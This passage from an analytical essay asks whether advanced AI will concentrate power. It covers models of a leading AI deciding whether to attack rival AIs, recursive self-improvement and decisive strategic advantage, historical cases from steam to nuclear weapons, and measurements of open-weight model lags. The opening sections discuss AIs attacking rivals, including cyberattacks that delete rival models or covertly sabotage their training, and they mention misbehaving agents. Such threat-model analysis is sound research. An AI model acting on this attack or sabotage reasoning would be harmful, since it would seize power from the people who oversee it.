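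If winning is worth 100 to the leader, failing 20 and leaving its rival alone 60, the leader attacks when it puts its chance of winning above 50%. If retaliation lowers the value of failing to −100, that chance has to be above 80%. If a failed attack leaves the leader no worse off than peace, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expected an attack in most cases unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

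A leader has less reason to attack when it has more rivals, because it must divide its resources among them and defeat every one. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each of four rivals, it has only a 41% chance of beating them all. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because another AI may already be preparing to attack.

The assumption that AIs can't bargain is harder to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued that a follower would have no reason to make concessions, since the leader could accept them and attack anyway, and that each side would have reason to mislead the other about its strength. But AIs that could read one another might overcome both problems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein lists the difficulty of interpreting AI systems among the reasons poor information could lead to war between AIs and people.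 Legibility may therefore allow a settlement, which would affect the outcome even if the lag and the time needed for attack or defence stayed the same.

The model also represents AIs rather than their owners. A leading AI that obeys a government will attack only if that government wants it to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

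### Can a lead grow by itself?

We have assumed a fixed lag so far, but a leader might use its AI to do AI research, build a better AI, and use that one to do still better research, a process called recursive self-improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with its nearest rival six months behind. The project needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore has a superintelligence after 12 months, while its rival's AI doesn't start doing most of the work of improving itself until month 15.

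Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model leaves out this advantage, because an attack's success in the model doesn't depend on how capable each AI is. They accepted that the shape of the takeoff would matter if success did depend on capability.

Whether the leader pulls away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI's research ability, x, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x^r a year, and a follower takes the same path four months later. The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's then depends on r.

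| r | Ratio when the follower starts | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.06 after ten years |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 at all times |
| 2 | 1.50 | 34 after 0.99 years |

If r is below 1, the difficulty of making improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to make them, and the leader's relative advantage shrinks. The advantage stays the same if r is 1 and grows ever faster if r is above 1. With r at 2, the leader's ability would become infinite after one year, so something would have to slow its growth before then. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

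Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader might not need such an explosion. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years might therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, or about four months if it were 100 times faster.

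Kokotajlo also rejected the common objection that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can use both its own ideas and everything others publish, so it has more ideas to work with than any rival, even if it produces only a small share of the world's research.

Kokotajlo later realized he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has three years' worth of secret ideas, and then everyone's research becomes ten times faster. Followers can now rediscover those ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to increase its stock of secrets tenfold, which is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one at the old pace. He still thought a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage,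 especially if that project did a large share of the important research.

A developer that keeps its best technology secret instead of selling it also has less money for chips. In a fast-growing economy, its investors may soon be unable to match the spending of companies that sell theirs. Selling access without releasing the weights partly avoids this problem, although customers may then distil the model. A government could avoid it by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project, so Kokotajlo's scenario seems more plausible for a large state than for a firm.

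### Hardware that is ready and waiting

The leader's advantage also depends on whether the last obstacle to advanced AI is software or hardware. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if it is software, computers will be cheap and plentiful by the time somebody overcomes it, so the first successful AI could be copied onto many machines at once. If the last obstacle is hardware, the first AI may need so much of it that only a few copies can run, and other developers may already know how to write the software.

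If a software breakthrough came ten years later than expected, and chip performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, the same money would pay for running about 54 times as many copies of the resulting model. Even today, a developer that trains a model on 50,000 chips and needs 50 to run each copy could then start 1,000 copies on those chips. The copies could immediately begin work on an attack, a defence or the next model.

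A rival that stole the software could also run many copies of it. So the later the software arrives, the more its owner gains by keeping it from rivals, and the more a leak would do to spread power.

### Why rivals might keep up

The argument that there will be many powers starts from how close the race is. If an AI's ability doubles every D months and its nearest rival is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a four-month lag, a yearly doubling gives the leader a 26% advantage, while a monthly doubling makes it 16 times as capable. To gain a large advantage, the leader therefore needs its ability to double several times within the lag.

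A lead may be difficult to turn into lasting control if each improvement requires a new model. Training a successor often takes three to six months, so a leader four months ahead might complete only one cycle. Today's models also produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, whereas early forecasters of self-improvement imagined machines thinking at the speed of a computer processor. Better algorithms can't remove every delay, because new data centres and power supplies still take months or years to build.

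Developers can also improve AI faster, without retraining the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how a change to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on a reasoning test from 13.3% to 38.3%. The new software kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. But developers can't repeat such changes indefinitely, and rivals can make them too.

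Evidence about diminishing returns is indirect. In the loss formula used to argue for "meek" models, each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. AI algorithms have also improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers and research spending have grown rapidly. This suggests that r is below 1, though AIs that learn new skills as they work might improve differently.

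Even a large lead in ability takes time to turn into control. Elections are years apart, and a company can't buy up all the world's chips or talent in a few months. A cyberattack on rivals' data centres would be much faster, and might delete their models or quietly introduce errors into their training. That speed makes the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity especially important. Rivals would have their own AI security engineers defending them.

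Rivals could also combine against the leader. Suppose four powers have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15. The leader can defeat any one of the others, but the second and third together are stronger, at 45. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European states repeatedly formed such coalitions against the strongest among them.

A coalition has to act before the leader outgrows it. If the leader's strength doubled every year while the others' stayed the same, it would be stronger than all three combined after about seven months. Each member would also prefer that the others take the losses in a fight, and the leader could offer one of them a separate deal. If the members shared their research, the leader could steal it from more places. A successful coalition might itself become a single power, particularly if its AIs merged their goals as Dai imagined.

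The comparison with human empires may make a stable balance of power look more likely than it is. Large empires have faced revolts, slow communication and self-serving officials. AIs with the same aims, like the loyal copies in Dai's argument, could avoid many of these problems. They could also send one another huge amounts of information directly, whereas people exchange a few ambiguous words a second. If developers could prevent misbehaviour like that of the agents in 2026, opposition from other powers might be the main limit on the leader's power.

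### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Developers already use AI for much of their own work. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. It also reported that Anthropic thinks people make less than 10% of the decisions about where its research goes.

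When AI speeds up programming, research speeds up by less, because programming is only part of the work. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The same research then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 times as long, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, and researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run.

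People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a controlled trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then. Measured gains from using AI to develop AI were also modest in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

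More recent tests directly measure AI's ability to do research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The best AI attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. MINT Research describes a similar result from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project in which human researchers rejected papers that AI agents had written.

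Models do much better when they have a clear target to optimise. Prime Intellect asked them to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and their best results combined techniques similar to published ones.

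These results suggest that AI speeds up the engineering side of research more than the search for new ideas. The developers don't claim to have reached full self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable, but may be close.

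A lead widens only if AI helps the leader more than its followers. In Prime Intellect's test, the open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap, compared with 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A follower can therefore get a good research assistant without building one.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its new AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. If its rival never gets a comparable AI, the lead grows by half a month every month, and after a year the rival would need ten months to reach the leader's position. If the rival gets an equally good AI after four months, the leader has by then done six months' worth of research that the rival hasn't. But the rival can now do that research in four months, so it is still four months behind.

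## Did these properties predict who gained power from earlier technologies?

Nobody knows yet how much AI will speed up its own development, but we know how steam power, electricity and the internet turned out. If copyability, legibility, modularity and training cost help predict who will gain power from AI, similar properties should have helped predict who gained power from these older technologies. Nuclear weapons are also worth comparing because they were expensive and secret from the start.

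Earlier technologies such as the steam engine had no training runs, so the nearest equivalent of training cost is the one-off expense of developing a design or building a plant. Copyability here means how easily a competitor could make a working version, and legibility means how much outsiders could learn about how a design worked and performed.

### Steam

Early steam engines pumped water out of mines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was reliable but burned a lot of coal, because it heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. The savings mattered most in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to bring in coal by sea. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) covers the next 80 years there.

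Local engineers could copy Watt's engine. It was also fairly modular. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton supplied drawings, supervision and a few important parts such as valves, and the mine installing the engine bought the rest elsewhere. The design had taken Watt years of expensive development, but a copier could skip most of that. The engine was only partly legible, because anyone with access to one could measure its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal, but no theory explained why one engine did better than another. Based on these properties, we would expect many firms to have soon started building Watt's engine and competing away his profits.

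The law prevented this, because Parliament had extended Watt's patent to 1800 and it covered every engine with a separate condenser. Boulton and Watt charged mines a third of what the mines saved on coal. For example, if a Watt engine burned 450 tons a year where a Newcomen engine would have burned 900, the mine would owe them the price of 150 tons. They put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall on such terms between 1777 and 1801. They also refused to license the invention, which held back Jonathan Hornblower's more advanced engine of 1781. Some mines hired local engineers to build engines that infringed the patent, but the courts upheld it in 1799.

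When Watt's patent expired, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt, and anyone could copy the engine. But the engines didn't improve. According to Nuvolari, the mines' investors were content to have stopped paying royalties and neglected their engines for a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the design, operating methods and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and chose not to patent it, and others adopted the design. Watt's best engines had reached a duty of about 26 million. Between 1821 and 1844 the Cornish average rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best engines passed 100 million.

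This is close to an experiment in legibility, because engineers were free to copy from 1800 but improved their engines rapidly only after they could see one another's results. But Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time as the reports, and higher steam pressure would have saved coal even if nobody had published anything. We also know less about the years before 1811, because there were no monthly figures.

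Investors and engineers in the Cornish mines had unusual reasons to publish how their engines performed. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good published result helped an engineer get the next one. Cornish engineers took out six steam patents between 1802 and 1810, but only six more in the next four decades.

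The engineers didn't get rich from this arrangement. The mine owner John Taylor wrote in 1830 that since Boulton and Watt's time "no one who has improved our engines has reaped pecuniary reward". The savings went to the mines' investors and to the landowners, who received a share of the ore. Like the mining company in Bostrom's example, they owned the ore that the shared methods made more valuable. Nuvolari's *Open source software development* compares the Cornish engineers to programmers who share their code.

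Steam technology spread slowly between countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates that countries adopted rail freight an average of 75 years after its invention, and steam and motor ships 119 years after theirs. Britain therefore had a long lead in a technology that its own engineers found easy to copy.

### Electricity

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, and the machines all ran at its speed. Electric motors could be small, which allowed a different arrangement.

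Electric motors were cheap and separable, and engineers understood them well enough to copy them where patents allowed. Power stations and wires were expensive enough to make each city's supply a natural monopoly. From these properties, a forecaster could have expected motors to spread to every workshop, many firms to make them, and a single company to supply each city's electricity.

Motors did spread, but it took decades. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, uses this delay to explain why computers had by then done little for productivity. New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity had made business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of David. Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that factory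 owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then move into lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Small electric motors spread mechanical power around the factory, but they didn't necessarily spread authority among the people who worked there. Managers decided where the machines went, and arranging them around the flow of work could give managers more control over its pace. The motors also helped small workshops that could not have afforded a steam engine. The same cheap, modular device could therefore strengthen workshop owners against large competitors and factory managers against workers.

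Few firms made electrical equipment. In 1892 two leading manufacturers merged to form General Electric. The early history *Electrical Machinery* estimates that the merged companies controlled about half of all American electrical patents, and more than half of the valuable ones. Four years later General Electric pooled its patents with those of Westinghouse, its main rival. Fleck's *The Building and Development of the American Electrical Manufacturing Industry* describes the following decades as the consolidation of a duopoly. As with Watt's engine, patents made a copyable product hard for outsiders to copy legally.

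Electricity supply became far more concentrated than the cost of wires can explain. By 1932 three groups controlled 45% of the electricity generated in the United States. Each was a pyramid of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, and some pyramids had up to ten layers. If each company controls the one below by owning half its shares, someone who owns half of the top company controls a company two levels down while having paid for only an eighth of it. With ten layers, they have paid for about a thousandth of the company at the bottom.

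High fixed costs explain why a city had one electricity company, but not why the same people controlled companies in distant cities that shared no wires. Common ownership saved some money on engineering and finance, but much of the concentration came from the rules of corporate ownership. More than two-thirds of the states had utility commissions by 1920, but these couldn't control companies that operated across state lines.

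Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which made holding companies register with the federal government and restricted where they could operate and what else they could own (Congressional Research Service, *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*). Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues found in *The Great Pyramids of America* (2015) that this Act, taxes on dividends paid between companies, and stronger protection for investors helped dissolve the country's business groups and discourage new ones. Power stations and wires worked much the same way before and after these reforms. Local electricity companies kept their monopolies, as their costs would suggest, while the national groups broke up because the law had changed.

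Countries adopted electricity an average of 49 years after its invention, by Fink and colleagues' estimate.

### The internet

The internet's basic protocols, the rules computers use to address and pass on data, are public documents that anyone may follow without paying, so they are easy to copy and fully legible. They are also modular, because anyone can invent a new service without asking the owners of the cables or changing how the network works. Joining costs little. All four properties suggest that power would spread, as many people in the 1990s expected.

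They were right about the protocols. No company owns email or the web, and millions of people and firms run their own websites. But a few companies came to dominate the services that most people use to find information and one another. In 2024 a US court found that Google had handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020.

These services have different properties from the protocols underneath. Outsiders can't see how a search engine ranks pages or copy the records of what its users clicked. Indexing the whole web and running the data centres to serve that index are very expensive. Social networks also benefit from the kind of network effect that protected Microsoft's operating system. A network of 1,000 people allows 499,500 pairs to communicate. If the same people are divided equally among ten networks that don't connect, only 49,500 pairs can. Email avoids this problem because users of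 one provider can write to users of another, so even a small provider's users can reach everyone. Most social network companies chose not to connect their networks in this way.

Internet use spread quickly among countries. Fink and colleagues put the average adoption lag at six years, though they had usable estimates for only 43 countries. By their measure, developing countries that had adopted the internet used it about 44% as intensively as rich countries did. Ownership of the largest services spread much less, and most belong to American or Chinese companies. China's government blocked many foreign services, which left room for domestic ones to grow. A country's people can therefore adopt a technology quickly while depending on foreign companies for it.

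### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb is difficult to copy because producing its fissile material (uranium or plutonium suitable for a chain reaction) requires an entire industry. The parts of a plutonium bomb have to work together so precisely that a builder can't easily combine parts from different designs. The general principles have been public since 1945, when the US government published a history of its atomic project, but most practical details were secret. These properties all suggest that few states would have the bomb, and only nine have it today.

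Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 study, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, that building a nuclear bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as money and access to secrets. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not write instructions that would let someone else do it. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on bomb design and given up.

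The original builders underestimated this problem. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

The best evidence comes from attempts to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, and had to repeat much of the experimental work. Britain took five years to build its copy, even though it had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they had written a manual from memory. In 1944, British planners expected their atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400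 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

Both countries also had to produce fissile material, so these delays don't measure tacit knowledge alone. A second American laboratory, Livermore, seems to offer a better comparison, because its staff could read Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, but Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar design, which may explain the failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that every other country's first test seems to have worked, which is evidence against their argument.

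Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a nuclear programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but Dennis thought this hardly sped up its programme.

This comparison applies more to the skill of training AI models than to the models themselves, because someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished product, like stealing a bomb rather than its blueprint.

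The number of nuclear powers also depends on whether states choose to build and keep the bomb. High costs help explain why most poor states have no nuclear weapons, but not why most rich states have none. Japan and Germany could afford them but rely on American protection and have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. South Africa built bombs and then gave them up.

### The four cases compared

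| | Steam | Electricity | Internet | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by rivals | Easy, but illegal until 1800 | Motors easy, subject to patents; supply networks hard | Protocols free; large platforms hard | Hard |
| Legibility to rivals | Poor, then good in Cornwall from 1811 | Good | Protocols good; platforms poor | Principles public, practice secret |
| Modularity | Fairly high | High | High | Low |
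| One-off cost | Moderate | Motors low; supply networks high | Joining low; large platforms high | Very high |
| Prediction | Many engine builders | Many makers and users of motors; one supplier per city | Many services; few large platforms | Few holders |
| Result among firms | One firm in control until 1800, then many engineers | Two main US equipment makers; three groups with 45% of US generation | Many websites; a few dominant platforms | Governments hold the weapons |
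| Result among states | Slow spread | Slow spread | Fast spread of use; ownership mostly American and Chinese | Nine holders |
| Law or policy that mattered | Watt's patent | Patent pool; 1935 Act | China's blocking of foreign services | Non-Proliferation Treaty and alliances |

Cost was the best predictor among the four properties. Nuclear weapons, electricity supply and large internet platforms were all expensive to create, and control over each became concentrated. Modularity alone was a poor predictor, since a few firms held great power for at least a generation in each of the three modular technologies. The properties also failed to predict Watt's long monopoly, the electrical duopoly and the national utility groups, all of which depended heavily on law.

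Legibility is harder to judge. Published results helped Cornish engineers build better engines, but most of the profit went to people who owned mines and land. The principles of the atomic bomb were public within weeks of its first use, but this did little to help states that lacked fissile material and experienced staff.

### A century of larger firms

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, so this section also looks at whole economies. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics to measure the largest corporations' share of American business between 1918 and 2018. Since the early 1930s, the share of corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations has risen from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the top 0.1% has risen from 47% to 88%.

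Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose more in industries that used more technology and had higher fixed costs. These industries also tended to grow faster. This fits the argument that a large one-off cost favours firms that can spread it over many customers.

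Electric motors, computers and the internet all spread during the century. If modular or easily copied technologies usually spread power among firms, we might expect concentration to have fallen for at least part of this period, but the long-run trend was upward. These technologies may have slowed the rise. We can't rule this out from the figures, because we can't observe the same economy without these technologies.

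Concentration in this sense is also very different from control by one actor, since the top 0.1% of American corporations includes thousands of companies. Kwon and colleagues caution that their figures don't measure market power, because higher concentration can accompany either more competition or less. When a national chain opens in a town with one local shop, large firms gain a bigger share of the economy, but the town's shoppers have more choice. Profits as a share of sales showed no long-run trend over the century, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth in monopoly.

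### Who gets a technology first, and who gains from it

Studies of how technologies spread among countries offer a broader test. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, although only 57% of their estimates were precise and plausible enough to use.

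Differences between technologies alone account for about 58% of the variation in these lags, and differences between countries alone for about 28%. The 58% includes everything that distinguishes one technology from another, including its date of invention, so it doesn't show that properties such as modularity can predict the spread of AI. The internet may have spread faster than electricity because it was more modular, or because by 1983 countries were richer, communications were better and the internet could use existing telephone lines.

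A technology's properties may help predict how long followers wait to adopt it, but a country's wealth, skills and institutions are a better guide to who leads. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' rankings are very similar from one technology to the next. It also found that gaps in the use of a typical technology close by about 4% a year. At that rate a gap would take about 17 years to halve, which is far too slow for followers to catch up in a contest decided by a lag of a few months.

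These studies measure the use of a technology, which can spread even if control of it doesn't. For example, Fink and colleagues' figures for 4G mobile networks show higher intensity of use in developing countries than in rich ones, after adjusting for income and other factors. But the underlying data are counts of people who live within range of a network. They don't show who owns the network, who made its equipment or who could switch it off.

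The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a theory that predicts who will adopt a military innovation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that an innovation's spread depends on how much each unit costs and how much a military has to reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, and innovations that require new ways of working favour organisations that are young or willing to experiment. Very few states adopt an innovation that is expensive and also requires major reorganisation. Aircraft carriers are his clearest example, because a navy needs the money to build the ship and years of practice at operating aircraft from it. Suicide bombing is cheap, but Horowitz argued that older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it partly because they had established ways of operating.

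Horowitz's theory overlaps only partly with the four properties of AI. The unit cost in his theory is closer to the cost of running a model than to the cost of training one, and none of the four properties covers how much an organisation must change to use a technology. If he is right, two armies with copies of the same model could gain very different amounts of power from it. An army that had to abolish half its staff jobs to use the model well might be slower to benefit than a new force built around it.

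Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that nations gain economic power from a general-purpose technology by using it widely, rather than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States overtook other powers because it spread new methods of making and using machines throughout its economy. In the 1980s, Japan challenged American firms in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, Ding argues, because computing spread more widely in the United States. Wide adoption requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding inventors.

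Suppose one country has the best AI, which raises productivity by 25% wherever firms use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy. Productivity across the whole economy rises by 2.5%. Another country has a weaker AI that raises productivity by 15%, but uses it in 60% of its economy, so its overall gain is 9%. On Ding's account, the second country would be gaining more power, and comparing the two by their number of frontier developers would be misleading.

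His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Each took decades, during which followers could buy or copy the leader's technology, and no leader could use its invention to stop them. The theory may therefore be a good guide if AI spreads as electricity did, but a poor one if a short lead lets one side disable its rivals. Horowitz's theory also concerns rival powers that survive long enough to adopt an innovation.

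### How much can history tell us?

The comparison of steam, electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons is a weak test, partly because there are so few cases. Even if we rate each property only as high or low, the four properties can combine in 16 ways. The four technologies cover at most four of these combinations, so many rules would fit the results equally well. The technologies also influenced one another. Steam drove many early electricity generators, and the internet runs on electricity.

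Hindsight is a more serious problem, because someone who knows who gained power can choose which layer of a technology to describe. They can describe the internet as open protocols to explain why anyone can start a website, or as expensive platforms to explain Google's power. Suppose each technology has two layers, and each layer is equally likely to concentrate power or spread it. Someone who picks one layer of each technology in advance has a 1 in 16 chance, about 6%, of being right about all four technologies. Picking after seeing the results raises that chance to about 32%, because there is a 75% chance that at least one layer fits the result for any given technology.

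The ratings in the table have this problem, because anyone rating the technologies today knows what happened. Researchers could reduce it by giving people descriptions written when each technology was new, with the names removed, and asking them to rate the properties. They could do this for all 31 technologies in Fink and colleagues' data and see whether the ratings predict how fast each one spread, after controlling for when it was invented. This would test predictions about countries' use of the technologies, but not about who owns or controls them.

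AI also differs from all four technologies in ways that could matter. Unlike a steam engine or a bomb, an AI model can be duplicated by copying a file. AI can also help design its successor, which a steam engine could not do. The internet, which also runs on software, may be the most similar of the four, but its history is the least clear evidence on whether these properties predict who gains power.

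The most informative evidence comes from cases in which power over a technology shifted while its physical properties stayed almost the same. Cornish mines used much the same kind of engine just before and after Watt's patent expired, so the sudden end of Boulton and Watt's orders shows how much the patent had been worth to them. The ownership of American power stations changed in 1935, although the stations themselves changed little. In both cases, lawmakers had a large effect on who held power.

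## How concentrated is power among frontier AI developers today?

Governments already influence who gains from AI, as they did with steam engines and power stations. To judge whether the four properties matter too, we need to know how power over AI is distributed now, which depends on what we measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on sale. This suggests that power is spreading. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, which suggests that power is concentrating. A third measure is who can keep a model or a discovery from everyone else.

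### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between the best models and open-weight models shows how soon an ability spreads beyond the control of the developer that first had it. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag averaged four months. Epoch AI calculated it for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

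Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a closed model on sale had matched its score to the day its weights became public. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of score thresholds on each and measures the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did.

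Others have measured single skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and Barry did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes a test of how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

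| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
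| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the model matched a Claude model from June at attacking three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same since July. The models anyone could download had still become much better at hacking, because the closed models they trailed had improved so much in the spring.

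### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement remains even among estimates for the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, puts it 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap it records. The table also includes AISI's results and results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June and CAISI also tested.

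| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long attacks on a simulated network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months | About 6 months |

Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. Their developers may train towards the tests or fail to remove the answers from their training data, and both are less likely when the questions are private. But *How far behind are open models?* also gives reasons why private benchmarks may exaggerate how far these models lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' computers to keep the questions secret, and faults there can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark, which may have helped its models.

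The measured lag also depends on the statistical test for catching up. Epoch AI used a lenient one, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

A lag also grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If each new open-weight leader starts s days behind and the next arrives g days later, the lag averages s + g/2 days. If s is 64 and g is 100, the average is 114 days, or nearly four months. A two-month lag at release is therefore consistent with a four-month average lag.

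Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that their lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since. *How far behind are open models?* shows that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. One good release can halve the lag, so a trend drawn from a few releases is weak evidence that power is concentrating or spreading.

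A lag in months also doesn't show how much less capable a follower is. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026 on AISI's short tasks. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. So although GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind, CAISI found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

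### What the leaders haven't released

All these figures compare models that people outside the developer can test. Epoch AI warned that they probably understate the real gap, because leading developers don't always release their most capable models. We can write the correction as

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

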